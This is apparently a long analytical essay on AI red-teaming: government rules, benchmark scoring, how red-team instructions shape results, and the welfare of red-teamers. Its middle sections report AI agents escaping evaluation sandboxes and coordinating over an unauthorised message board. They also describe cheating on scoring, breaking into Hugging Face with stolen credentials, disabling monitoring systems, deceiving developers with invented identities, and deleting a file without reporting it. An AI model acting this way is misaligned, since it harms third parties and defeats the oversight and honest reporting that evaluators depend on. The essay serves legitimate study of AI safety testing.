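Government interest in red-teaming gave civil society groups an occasion to demand access to AI systems, but no power to obtain it. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief from the same month, Friedler, Singh and colleagues warned against treating red-teaming as a seal of approval. They wanted developers to give outside groups full access, publish what testers found and set aside money to fix the problems. Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024), in *Red Teaming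 AI*, feared that red-teaming could become a rubber stamp. They argued that a vague term helps companies, because whoever defines red-teaming also decides what the company has to answer for.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then other governments had begun to set their own rules. The United States later returned to the subject with a different kind of test.

| Measure | What developers are asked to do | Legal force |
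|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Report red-team results to the government | Binding until January 2025 |
| Chinese standard for public generative AI services, February 2024 | Keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions; at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable | Used when services register with the authorities |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Conduct and document adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025 |
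| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Follow detailed steps for assessing risk, normally including outside evaluation | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the Act |
| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Binding since January 2026 |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Give the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities | Voluntary |

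The EU's duty applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. The Act mentions red-teaming as an example of adversarial testing and lets the developer choose the attacks. Its timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce these rules from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Chinese standard relies on a fixed set of test questions rather than on attacks. Like the EU, China did not leave engineers to decide what safety means, and the standard's list of unacceptable answers includes threats to state power as well as discrimination.

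Most risk management by AI companies was still voluntary in early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped write. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models.

### A secret test in Washington

The American order of June 2026 covers much less than its predecessor. It addresses a model's ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks, but not discriminatory answers. Participating developers give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government has no authority to approve or block the release, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes.

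The threshold for inclusion is classified. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps to set it and also decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that this leaves nobody outside to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that government-funded research centres such as MITRE check the assessments, because these centres don't depend on AI developers for money. But they do depend on the government, so they could more easily resist pressure from companies than from the agencies that sponsor them. The NSA won a similar argument in the early 1980s over who should grade secure computers, but it published the criteria for those grades in the Orange Book.

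The White House finished its testing framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials withheld key ones despite an agreement with the group. Some secrecy may be justified, since a published threshold could show developers how to stay just below it and a published test could show attackers what works. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the test is any good. On 29 September the White House announced a further order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence'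 executive order and industry accord*).

### An agreed name without an agreed meaning

The most widely accepted idea about red-teaming is that a responsible developer attacks its own model before releasing it. Companies advertise the practice, and European law requires a form of it. Even Friedler and colleagues want it to continue as part of a broader assessment.

People agree much less about what red-teaming is. Some specialists who had worked on red teams in other fields told Singh and colleagues that testers who type provocative prompts into a chatbot overlook lessons from those fields. Gillespie and colleagues report that practitioners are still working out how red-teaming relates to ordinary evaluation, bug bounties and the break-in exercises used in computer security.

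It is also unclear what counts as success in red-teaming, partly because people disagree about which answers are harmful. Fazelpour and colleagues point out that testers may also be unable to verify whether a model's recipe for a biological weapon would work. In their example of a health care chatbot, engineers from a rival company could report that it seems safe but miss faults that advocates for poorly served patients would look for.

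Within three years, the US government's priorities changed from a list that included discrimination to a classified measure of hacking ability. This looks like what Pinch and Bijker call redefinition of the problem.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, a test of AI models' hacking ability led to a real attack. OpenAI was evaluating agents, AI models that carry out tasks on a computer, on a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment. On 21 July, the company announced that agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown weakness.

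METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings for the week of 7 to 13 July, when about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every problem in the test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the results. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

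The investigators concluded that most of the agents were trying to learn how the scoring worked, although early reports said they had gone after the answers. A repair that only protected the answers better would not stop an agent that was looking for the scoring rules. The evidence was imperfect, because 7 per cent of the transcripts examined were fakes, according to noze.

OpenAI decided how much access the outside investigators had. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, from Redwood, worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions (beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the statement). One reader of a copy on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, thought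 the terms were far too restrictive. The reader wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and a law to compel it if companies refused. Aviation's record gives some support to this, because its investigators can examine the wreckage even if the manufacturer objects.

### How the incident changed expectations

Until then, people had usually worried that a weak safety test would miss something. Now a test had itself harmed a company that had not agreed to take part, much as fallout from nuclear tests had reached people far away. Problems also arose in tests outside OpenAI. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in August, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception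 during safety tests*, that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the UK's own evaluations.

Testers changed their methods. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AI Security Institute checked whether the model would attack outside targets when asked only to complete a cybersecurity test. This time another AI model simulated the whole setting, so no attack could reach a real computer. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more such attacks by this model than by two earlier OpenAI models. In some runs the model invented identities to deceive software developers. The institute had switched off the filters meant to block this behaviour, so the result shows what the model attempts rather than what users would encounter. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, advised, but did not require, evaluators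 to read the records of each test for signs of cheating, using AI to help sort through them.

Others wanted companies to have obligations. METR called on them to log such incidents and have outsiders investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' findings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. Members of Congress demanded urgent action, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

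On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public about safety and knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. He calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the community, and asks a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that Bonta is singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

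If the court accepts the argument, a developer could be liable for how it runs its tests as well as for what it sells. American carmakers lost a similar protection in 1968, when a court ruled that they had to design for crashes they did not intend. But the suit also relies on problems that OpenAI itself disclosed, including its October report that agents inside the company could disable the systems monitoring them. Other developers may decide to investigate or publish less as a result. California's reporting law and the EU code reduce that temptation only for incidents serious enough to be covered.

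### An outside rating

Most public information about the safety of AI models comes from the companies that make them. On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares models from different developers on 17 sets of tests. One set measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, which is known as "reward hacking". *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

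| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Most of these figures come directly from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives those for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap between OpenAI's two models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide to be. A model's developer is only a rough guide to its result, since Google's three models range from 8 to almost 63 per cent.

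*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that these figures should be taken seriously because cheating on small tasks suggests worse behavior where more is at stake. That is a projection in Pinch's sense. An Anthropic study in August lends it some support, since models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Even so, a model that cheats a tenth as much is not necessarily ten times as safe.

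Published ratings led carmakers to strengthen their cars, and they now give AI companies near the bottom of this table a similar reason to improve their models. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also means that neither the developer nor anyone else outside Gray Swan can fully check a bad score. Gray Swan also sells AI security, so it has a less direct interest in safety than the insurers who pay for crash ratings, and it may gain customers when models look dangerous.

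### Imitation, law or results?

DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures all appear in this history, but at different times. Developers were red-teaming in 2022, before the American order or the EU Act, so law cannot explain how the practice began, though it may help explain why it lasted. Companies kept publishing safety frameworks in 2025 after the American order was revoked that January. But they also knew that the European duty would apply from August, so this does not prove that they would have continued without any law.

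Imitation fits the period after ChatGPT's release better. Companies were releasing a new kind of product, nobody knew how to show that it was safe, and competitors could see and copy each other's red teams. Customers also pressed companies for reliable chatbots.

Professional training had a more mixed effect. Security specialists and moderators helped red-teaming spread by bringing their methods into AI companies. But no single profession had trained them all, and their methods differed. This may be why so many organisations used the term "red-teaming" for different practices.

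A simpler explanation is that red-teaming spread because it found faults that other methods missed. An ordinary evaluation measures a model against expectations set in advance, whereas a red-teamer can follow up a strange answer and find something nobody expected. Companies have also acted on test results. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, though this testing covered more than red-teaming.

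Attackers also keep succeeding. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get 26 models to misbehave, and 157,308 attempts (2.8 per cent) worked. If the developers had already red-teamed these models, the contest is evidence that attacks find faults and that the earlier red-teaming missed many.

To show that companies adopted red-teaming because of its results, someone would need to compare what red teams and other methods found in the same models, and show that companies acted on the difference. Companies adopted the practice too quickly after ChatGPT for much evidence of that kind to exist. Some of the best-known faults were also found in other ways. A journalist described Bing's behaviour after its release, users found Gemini's images of soldiers, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.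 Fault-finding probably explains why engineers value red-teaming, but it is a weaker explanation for why companies mention it in their launch announcements. A company that red-teamed a model it never meant to sell, and fixed the faults it found, would be better evidence that results drove adoption.

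## How far do AI safety results depend on how the test is set up?

Comparing what red teams and other testers find in the same model requires counting the faults, and people count them differently. Sociologists of testing have long argued that testers help to create what they find. Researchers can measure how much this happens with AI models by questioning the same model thousands of times and changing one part of the test at a time.

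### One set of answers, two success rates

Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts they judge to have produced the unwanted behaviour. Suppose a tester sends each of two models 20 requests for help with a burglary and sorts the answers into four kinds.

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 10 | 14 |
| Explains in general terms how burglars work | 5 | 1 |
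| Gives instructions that would fail | 3 | 0 |
| Gives instructions that would work | 2 | 5 |

If every answer except a refusal counts as harmful, the attack success rate is 50 per cent (10/20) for model A and 30 per cent (6/20) for model B. If only working instructions count, the rate is 10 per cent for model A and 25 per cent for model B. The same answers therefore make model A look more dangerous under the first definition and model B under the second. The narrow definition suits someone who worries about burglaries, while the broad one might suit a bank that doesn't want its chatbot to discuss burglary at all.

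Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, found gaps of this kind among five published benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a scoring rule. All five take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. Thirteen openly available models answered every prompt once, and the researchers then scored each answer by all five methods. Each method consists of an AI model that acts as judge, its instructions and a threshold. These are the average scores for the answers to one benchmark's prompts, those of ForbiddenQuestions:

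| Scoring method | What makes an answer unsafe | Average score (1 = all unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It answers the question to some degree | 0.97 |
| StrongREJECT | It does not refuse, and is specific and convincing | 0.45 |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | It complies in a way that clearly breaks the policy | 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | 0.12 |

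The top score is partly due to a judge that calls almost any answer unsafe, whatever the prompts. Without that judge, the highest score is still almost four times the lowest. Across all the benchmarks, changing the scoring method moved the result more than changing the prompts did for eight of the 13 models, a comparison Khan and Hadfield-Menell call suggestive. They changed the judge, its instructions and the threshold together, so they cannot say which mattered most.

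The choice of benchmark had less effect on which models ranked as most and least safe. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models altered to stop them refusing were always among the four least safe. The rankings of the models in between varied much more, and one model adapted for finance ranged over nine places.

Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. For fraud, the benchmarks ranked the models in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 means identical orders. For privacy, the correlation was only 0.29. A benchmark's privacy ranking was closer to its own rankings for unrelated harms (0.69) than to other benchmarks' privacy rankings. A buyer who wants a model that protects privacy could therefore get a different recommendation from each benchmark.

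### Changing the form of the question

The layout of a question can change a safety score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 questions, both with and without a list of possible answers. On questions that test whether a model simply agrees with the user, the share of acceptable answers rose from 34 per cent with the list to 53 per cent without it. On questions about social bias, it rose from 94 to 99 per cent. But scores on general exam questions fell from 85 to 76 per cent when the list was removed.

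These gaps reflect differences in both question format and scoring, because a program checked the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the others. They show that the procedure as a whole affects the results, but not that the models behaved more safely in one format. The procedure also affected which model did best. The model least inclined to agree with users was GPT-5.2 on the multiple-choice questions and Claude Opus 4.6 on the others.

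Gringras's main experiment compared models used directly with models inside a "scaffold", software that calls a model several times to complete one task. It covered six leading models from February 2026 and produced 60,112 scored answers. Two of the scaffolds lowered the overall safety score by less than one percentage point. A third, which splits each question into parts and sends them to separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. The copies seldom received the list of possible answers, so part of this drop may come from the changed question rather than the model's behaviour.

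The average also combined opposite effects. On the questions about agreeing with users, the third scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and so repeated the analysis without that model. The third scaffold still lowered the overall score, by 5.6 points.

### What red-teamers are told to do

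Benchmarks come with prompts, but red-teamers write their own, so they need instructions on what to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated, and found that the instructions varied in thirteen ways. Some concern the text itself: how narrowly it specifies a subject, how long it is, whether it gives examples, whether it defines harm and what it forbids. Others concern the attackers' expertise, their role, the system they attack and how they access it, how they report, who judges the results, how much time they have, whether they work at the same time and how much they are paid.

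Red-teaming exercises were set up in very different ways. Some organisers simply told people to make the model behave badly, while others gave them a list of harms with definitions. Exercises lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Organisers often limited what human attackers could do, whereas AI attackers were commonly told to ignore ethical limits.

To measure the effect of such differences, Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. They had an AI model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the next named loss of life, and the most detailed added instructions for making the poison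 ricin.

The same AI model then played the attacker throughout. It wrote 100 attacks for each of the 45 sets of instructions and used a standard automated method to refine them against each of five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success. Discarding failed runs left 20,812 results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
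|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The success rate for physical harm and autonomy fell as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7 to 16.0 per cent and then rose to 22.7. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming something as dangerous as ricin triggers refusals that a vaguer request avoids. But each level of detail used only one example of each kind of harm, so the topic changed along with the detail. For autonomy, the more detailed instructions were about copyright, and the most detailed named a passage from the novel *Snow Crash*.

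The instructions affected what the attacker wrote as well as how often it succeeded. In one self-harm attack, the attacker used Gray Swan's text and asked the target to act as a forum moderator searching for distressed users. In another, it used Anthropic's text and asked the target to act as a therapist speaking to a client in crisis. A team using only one of these texts might never have tried the other approach.

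The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker because the researchers did not add or remove them. They relied on five original texts that also differed in many other ways, and five is too few to separate the effects of examples and definitions from those of the other differences. The researchers plausibly suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a definition may make requests easier to recognise as harmful.

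### How much the instructions matter

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the kind of harm in the instructions affected attack success nearly as much as the choice of target model. They estimate that a typical difference between target models changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.31, and a typical difference between kinds of harm changed them by a factor of 1.24. If the success rate started at 17 per cent, the first factor would raise it to about 21 per cent and the second to about 20 per cent.

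That conclusion holds only for targets with similar defences. When the researchers added a leading commercial model, which resisted far more attacks, the factor for the choice of target rose to about 5.7. A change of that size could cut a success rate of 17 per cent to less than 4 per cent. Even in the original experiment, their full statistical model explained only about a tenth of the variation in results.

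Results from the commercial model partly supported the other findings. When it was the only target, detail, examples and definitions still made a difference, but length had no clear effect. When a version of it was the attacker, more attacks succeeded, and both length and detail made a difference. The effects of examples and definitions were clear only when the researchers did not adjust for other differences between the five original texts, so those differences could explain the effects.

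It is also unclear how well an AI attacker can substitute for a human one. Feffer and colleagues gave their AI attacker instructions meant for people, who can ask an organiser what a sentence means or draw on their own experience. Some of its first attempts, such as a request to explain climate change, were useless as attacks. The researchers say that simulations cannot replace studies of human red-teamers, and the size of these effects might be quite different with human attackers.

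If a red team reports few privacy faults, readers need to know whether anyone told it to look for them. Feffer and colleagues want organisers to publish the instructions they give red teams. If the full text would help attackers, organisers could describe the instructions using the thirteen features instead.

### Who chooses the prompts

Many testers start from a dataset of prompts that someone else wrote. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who worked with such datasets. Twelve had made their own and ten had reused existing ones. All had a background in computer science. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are better evidence about academic research than about what companies do before a launch.

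The interviewees' training influenced how they understood red-teaming. Twenty treated it as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts, an approach familiar from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. They wanted to try as wide a range of prompts as possible and find many successful attacks. The other two came from research on language processing and treated red-teaming as text classification. They started with labelled examples of harmful content and measured how accurately a system detected it.

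People who reused a dataset usually inherited its definition of harm. This let them compare their results fairly with earlier papers, but they also inherited the dataset's gaps. One interviewee found that most of the more than 100 harmful actions in a dataset were rewordings of each other. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a dataset because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them.

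Researchers who made their own datasets also had to choose what to include. For one dataset about social stigmas, the researchers asked people for examples and consulted research papers, then kept the stigmas that they and people living in the United States found reasonable. This process could easily have left out a stigma that matters mainly in another country.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that interviewees often ignored the setting in which people would use a model. Nineteen of the 22 studied single requests, although a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may explain it after a longer conversation. The interviewees rarely asked who might be harmed, so their tests did not distinguish a child from an adult. None had worked with experts outside computer science on red-teaming, though some thought it would help.

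Several interviewees knew that language and local law also mattered. One asked a model in English and Chinese whether long phone use would affect his eyesight. The English answer was a sarcastic warning that it would ruin his vision, while the Chinese answer was not to worry. Another, who was working abroad, could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law was different at home. A dataset in one language with one label per prompt would miss both problems.

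### What benchmark developers do with their own tests

*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks, most of whom worked in industry. The developers hoped that benchmarks would measure progress, allow comparisons and help hold companies to account, but they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those in industry relied on red-teaming, records of how people used their products, and user feedback.

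Some of the five benchmark developers in the study did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks, which gave them little reason to maintain them. Only one regularly updated a benchmark. He estimated an expiry date for each dataset, because prompts that appear online can end up in a model's training data. The others had not updated theirs since publication and did not plan to, mostly because it would take too much time and money. The study cannot show how common this is, because it included only five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' contacts.

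The developers also disagreed about how to handle disputes among the people labelling answers. One, who worked on mental health, held repeated training sessions to help clinical experts agree on what was harmful. Another thought a benchmark should record the range of views, since people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes. Developers who drop every disputed case leave out some of the hardest ones, but if they keep them all, a good score becomes harder to interpret.

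### Do testers invent the harms?

These studies show that safety results depend on choices about prompts, instructions and scoring, but not that the harms are invented. A working recipe for ricin is dangerous whatever score a judge gives it. In the burglary example, model B gives five sets of working instructions under either definition. The definition affects how prominent they are in the result, and the prompts affect whether anyone finds them.

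Harms such as hate speech and breaches of privacy are a harder case, because people disagree about where they begin. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that scoring methods often gave conflicting scores to answers that explained something harmful, such as how someone could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information, without giving usable instructions. Some of these conflicts may reflect different views of harm, but others may be mistakes by an AI judge. The researchers did not have people settle the disputed cases, so their results do not show which are which.

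A high attack success rate can also exaggerate the danger. An interviewee in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study pointed out that a model may answer a question about bombs with fictional instructions that pose no real risk. A judge that checks only whether the model cooperated would still count that answer as a successful attack.

### One standard test or many?

Standard tests are easier to reproduce, and they make it harder for a company to pick the scoring rule under which its model looks best. Khan and Hadfield-Menell argue that rules such as the EU AI Act require evaluation but don't define valid evidence clearly enough, which leaves developers free to choose what evidence to use. A fixed test can also show whether a new version of a model is better than the last one, if the test's prompts have not leaked into the training data.

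The case for varying safety tests is that different instructions produce different attacks, and a test designed for one country or product may not suit another. Li and colleagues want developers to keep revising their evaluations to reflect how people use a model, with public benchmarks as a supplement.

Combining several standard tests into one score does not clearly solve the problem. Gringras estimated how reliably a combined score from the four benchmarks would distinguish between models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to show whether the combined score is reliable.

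A more promising compromise is to standardise what testers report and let the attacks vary. Khan and Hadfield-Menell want testers to disclose the judge, its instructions and the threshold, and to show whether their conclusion holds under a different scoring method. This need not take much work, because testers can save a model's answers and score them again under several definitions. Rescoring would reveal cases like the burglary example, where the definition determines which model appears safer. But it cannot reveal faults that nobody looked for, so organisers would still need to vary the attackers and their instructions.

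## Who does AI red-teaming, and does public participation give outsiders a say?

Organisers who want different attacks can recruit people with different knowledge. At the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in 2023, a community college student asked a chatbot about her home town in India, which she said even Google had no information about. It gave a general answer with nothing specific to the town. Singh and colleagues, who interviewed the student, distinguish three kinds of expertise in red-teaming: knowledge of how models work, knowledge of a field such as medicine, and knowledge from living in a particular community. A company can recruit people with all three and still decide by itself what to test and what to fix.

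### The workforce

The people who do this work have very different terms of employment, as both Gillespie and colleagues and Singh and colleagues describe.

| Who | What they get | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | A salary and job security | They may be unable to refuse a task or criticise the company in public |
| Invited experts | Fees, or sometimes only prestige, contacts or free use of a model | They often have to sign confidentiality agreements |
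| Crowdworkers | Pay for each task | They earn more by working fast and have few labour protections |
| Specialist firms | Contracts with AI companies | The company whose model they attack is their customer |
| Volunteers | Experience, recognition or a chance of a prize | They depend on developers for access |

In two early exercises, OpenAI invited specialists to test GPT-4, while Anthropic used crowdworkers with no special training, who both attacked the model and judged its answers. To earn more, some crowdworkers wrote a template, such as a request for an insulting word for X that starts with Y, and filled in many values of X and Y. This produced many attacks with little variety.

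By 2026, red-teaming had spread to more departments. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which presents a tool for writing attacks from the viewpoint of an imagined person, describes policy analysts, product managers and subject experts working alongside AI researchers. Many of them don't know the technical vocabulary of attacks, and they have to fit red-teaming around a product's release schedule. A safety specialist in industry had earlier told Singh and colleagues that her team red-teamed only major releases, because testing every small change would cost too much and slow down experiments. Members of the public still take part, for example in Gray Swan's contest.

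AI models now do much of the attacking, mainly because they are fast and cheap. Most of the exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed used automated attackers, though that does not show how companies divide working hours between people and models. DeepMind's 2022 study used about ten times as many prompts as Anthropic's study with crowdworkers. DeepMind also traced one offensive joke to hundreds of copies in the model's training data, which gave the developers specific text to remove. People still have to choose what an automated attacker looks for and decide what to do about the results.

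Outsiders can't tell how much of the work each group does or which group finds the worst faults. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* that few researchers, if any, had studied red-teaming itself, and that confidentiality agreements often hid it. Their team included people who led red-teaming at OpenAI and Microsoft. Two years later, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues relied on interviews partly because researchers could rarely watch red-teamers at work. Even university projects usually stayed confidential until publication.

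These agreements let companies share unfinished models, but they can also keep information from the companies themselves. Some contracted red-teamers told Singh and colleagues that they had avoided raising a safety issue with the company that hired them. They feared that discussing it under the agreement would bar them from speaking or writing about it publicly.

### The comparison with content moderation

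Gillespie and colleagues argue that AI companies risk repeating the history of social media, where platforms decided in private what counted as harmful, passed moderation to contractors and neglected the psychological harm it caused. Early moderators followed a rule of thumb, "Feel bad? Take it down," and companies adjusted their decisions after users or journalists complained. Similarly, OpenAI said it began testing GPT-4 by guessing where the risks were highest, then tested those areas and adjusted along the way. That is a sensible way to begin, but people outside the company cannot dispute judgements they cannot see.

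Platforms later outsourced much of their moderation, often to countries with lower wages. Gillespie and colleagues see AI companies similarly shifting red-teaming to vendors that already supply labelled data. The pay for related work gives some reason for concern. Singh and colleagues cite a report that Kenyan workers earned about $2 an hour labelling data to make ChatGPT safer.

Some content moderators developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and groups of them sued their employers. Many big platforms responded slowly, but most now offer mental health support and limit how much of the worst material a moderator sees. AI companies could adopt such measures from the start.

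The comparison comes from an essay, not a field study, so it can't show how often red-teamers suffer as moderators did. Red-teamers also have to think up something harmful and coax a model into producing it, while moderators judge what someone else has posted. Company red-teamers and invited experts have more bargaining power than most moderators, so the comparison fits crowdworkers and vendors' staff best.

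Gillespie and colleagues doubted that machines would ever fully take over such judgements, and warned that automation could make the remaining human work harder to see. Automated attackers have since become common, but Feffer and colleagues point out that people who review the output of automated attacks face much the same exposure as people who write attacks themselves.

### Red-teamers' wellbeing

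To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, a tester may have to repeatedly adopt the coded language of white supremacists and record what the model produces. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this "interactional labor" and argues that it can harm people in ways that viewing such material does not. The paper argues mainly by analogy with other jobs, such as acting, therapy and conflict photography.

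Pendse and colleagues answer the objection that nobody gets hurt when a tester abuses a chatbot by pointing to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner and showed physical signs of stress, even though they knew the learner wasn't real. The reaction was weaker but still measurable when they could only exchange text with the learner, which is closer to typing prompts. The experiment makes lasting distress among red-teamers plausible, but it only measured reactions to a single laboratory session.

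Direct evidence on how red-teaming affects the people who do it is mixed. Pendse and colleagues summarise interviews by Zhang and co-authors in which red-teamers described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, constant alertness and moral injury, which is the distress of having acted against one's conscience. Anthropic's crowdworkers reported feeling positive about their tasks. Anthropic had consulted content moderation professionals about how to protect them, which may have helped. The interviews show that some red-teamers suffer but don't establish how many, and a company's survey of its own workers may miss harm that appears later.

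*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a South Korean experiment in which 20 people tried to get a language model to express prejudice against their own group. All had attended universities outside Seoul, whose graduates many Koreans regard as inferior. Each session lasted 120 to 150 minutes and paid $38, or about $15 to $19 an hour. The researchers measured participants' mood, self-esteem and awareness of stigma before and after.

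Participants used their experiences of discrimination to decide what to ask. They reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group, but also a greater sense of agency, because they felt they were protecting others from the same treatment. The researchers had sensibly turned away seven applicants whose answers to a screening questionnaire suggested symptoms of trauma, so the study may understate the harm to people recruited with less care.

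Despite the risk, a company has good reason to ask such people, because it may otherwise miss the faults that affect them most. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did.

Workers can weigh the risk only if someone tells them about it. *Locating Risk* (2025), based on interviews with 23 people who design tasks for crowdworkers, describes a lack of standard procedures or clear guidance for telling workers about risks. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports sessions with 15 task designers, 11 workers and 3 representatives of crowdwork platforms, who disagreed about how specific a warning should be and how much choice workers should have. A precise warning helps a worker decide, but it may describe something upsetting.

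Offering help may not be enough either. The organisers of the DEF CON event had therapists on call, and when nobody used them, the organisers took this as a sign that the event was safe. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may need help but not ask for it, because of stigma or because they don't recognise the problem. Employees may also worry that a company monitoring their mood will use the information against them.

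### Four public events

DEF CON was the largest of four public experiments in 2023 and 2024. Singh and colleagues observed all of them except Adversarial Nibbler, which they describe from published accounts.

| Event | Who took part | What they tested | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Nibbler, from July 2023 | Anyone who joined an online challenge | Whether harmless-looking prompts made image generators produce harmful pictures | A published method and examples for improving the safety of models |
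| DEF CON, August 2023 | More than 2,000 volunteers, from security professionals to novices | Language models from eight developers, for 21 kinds of fault | A public dataset and report, then a bug bounty in 2024 |
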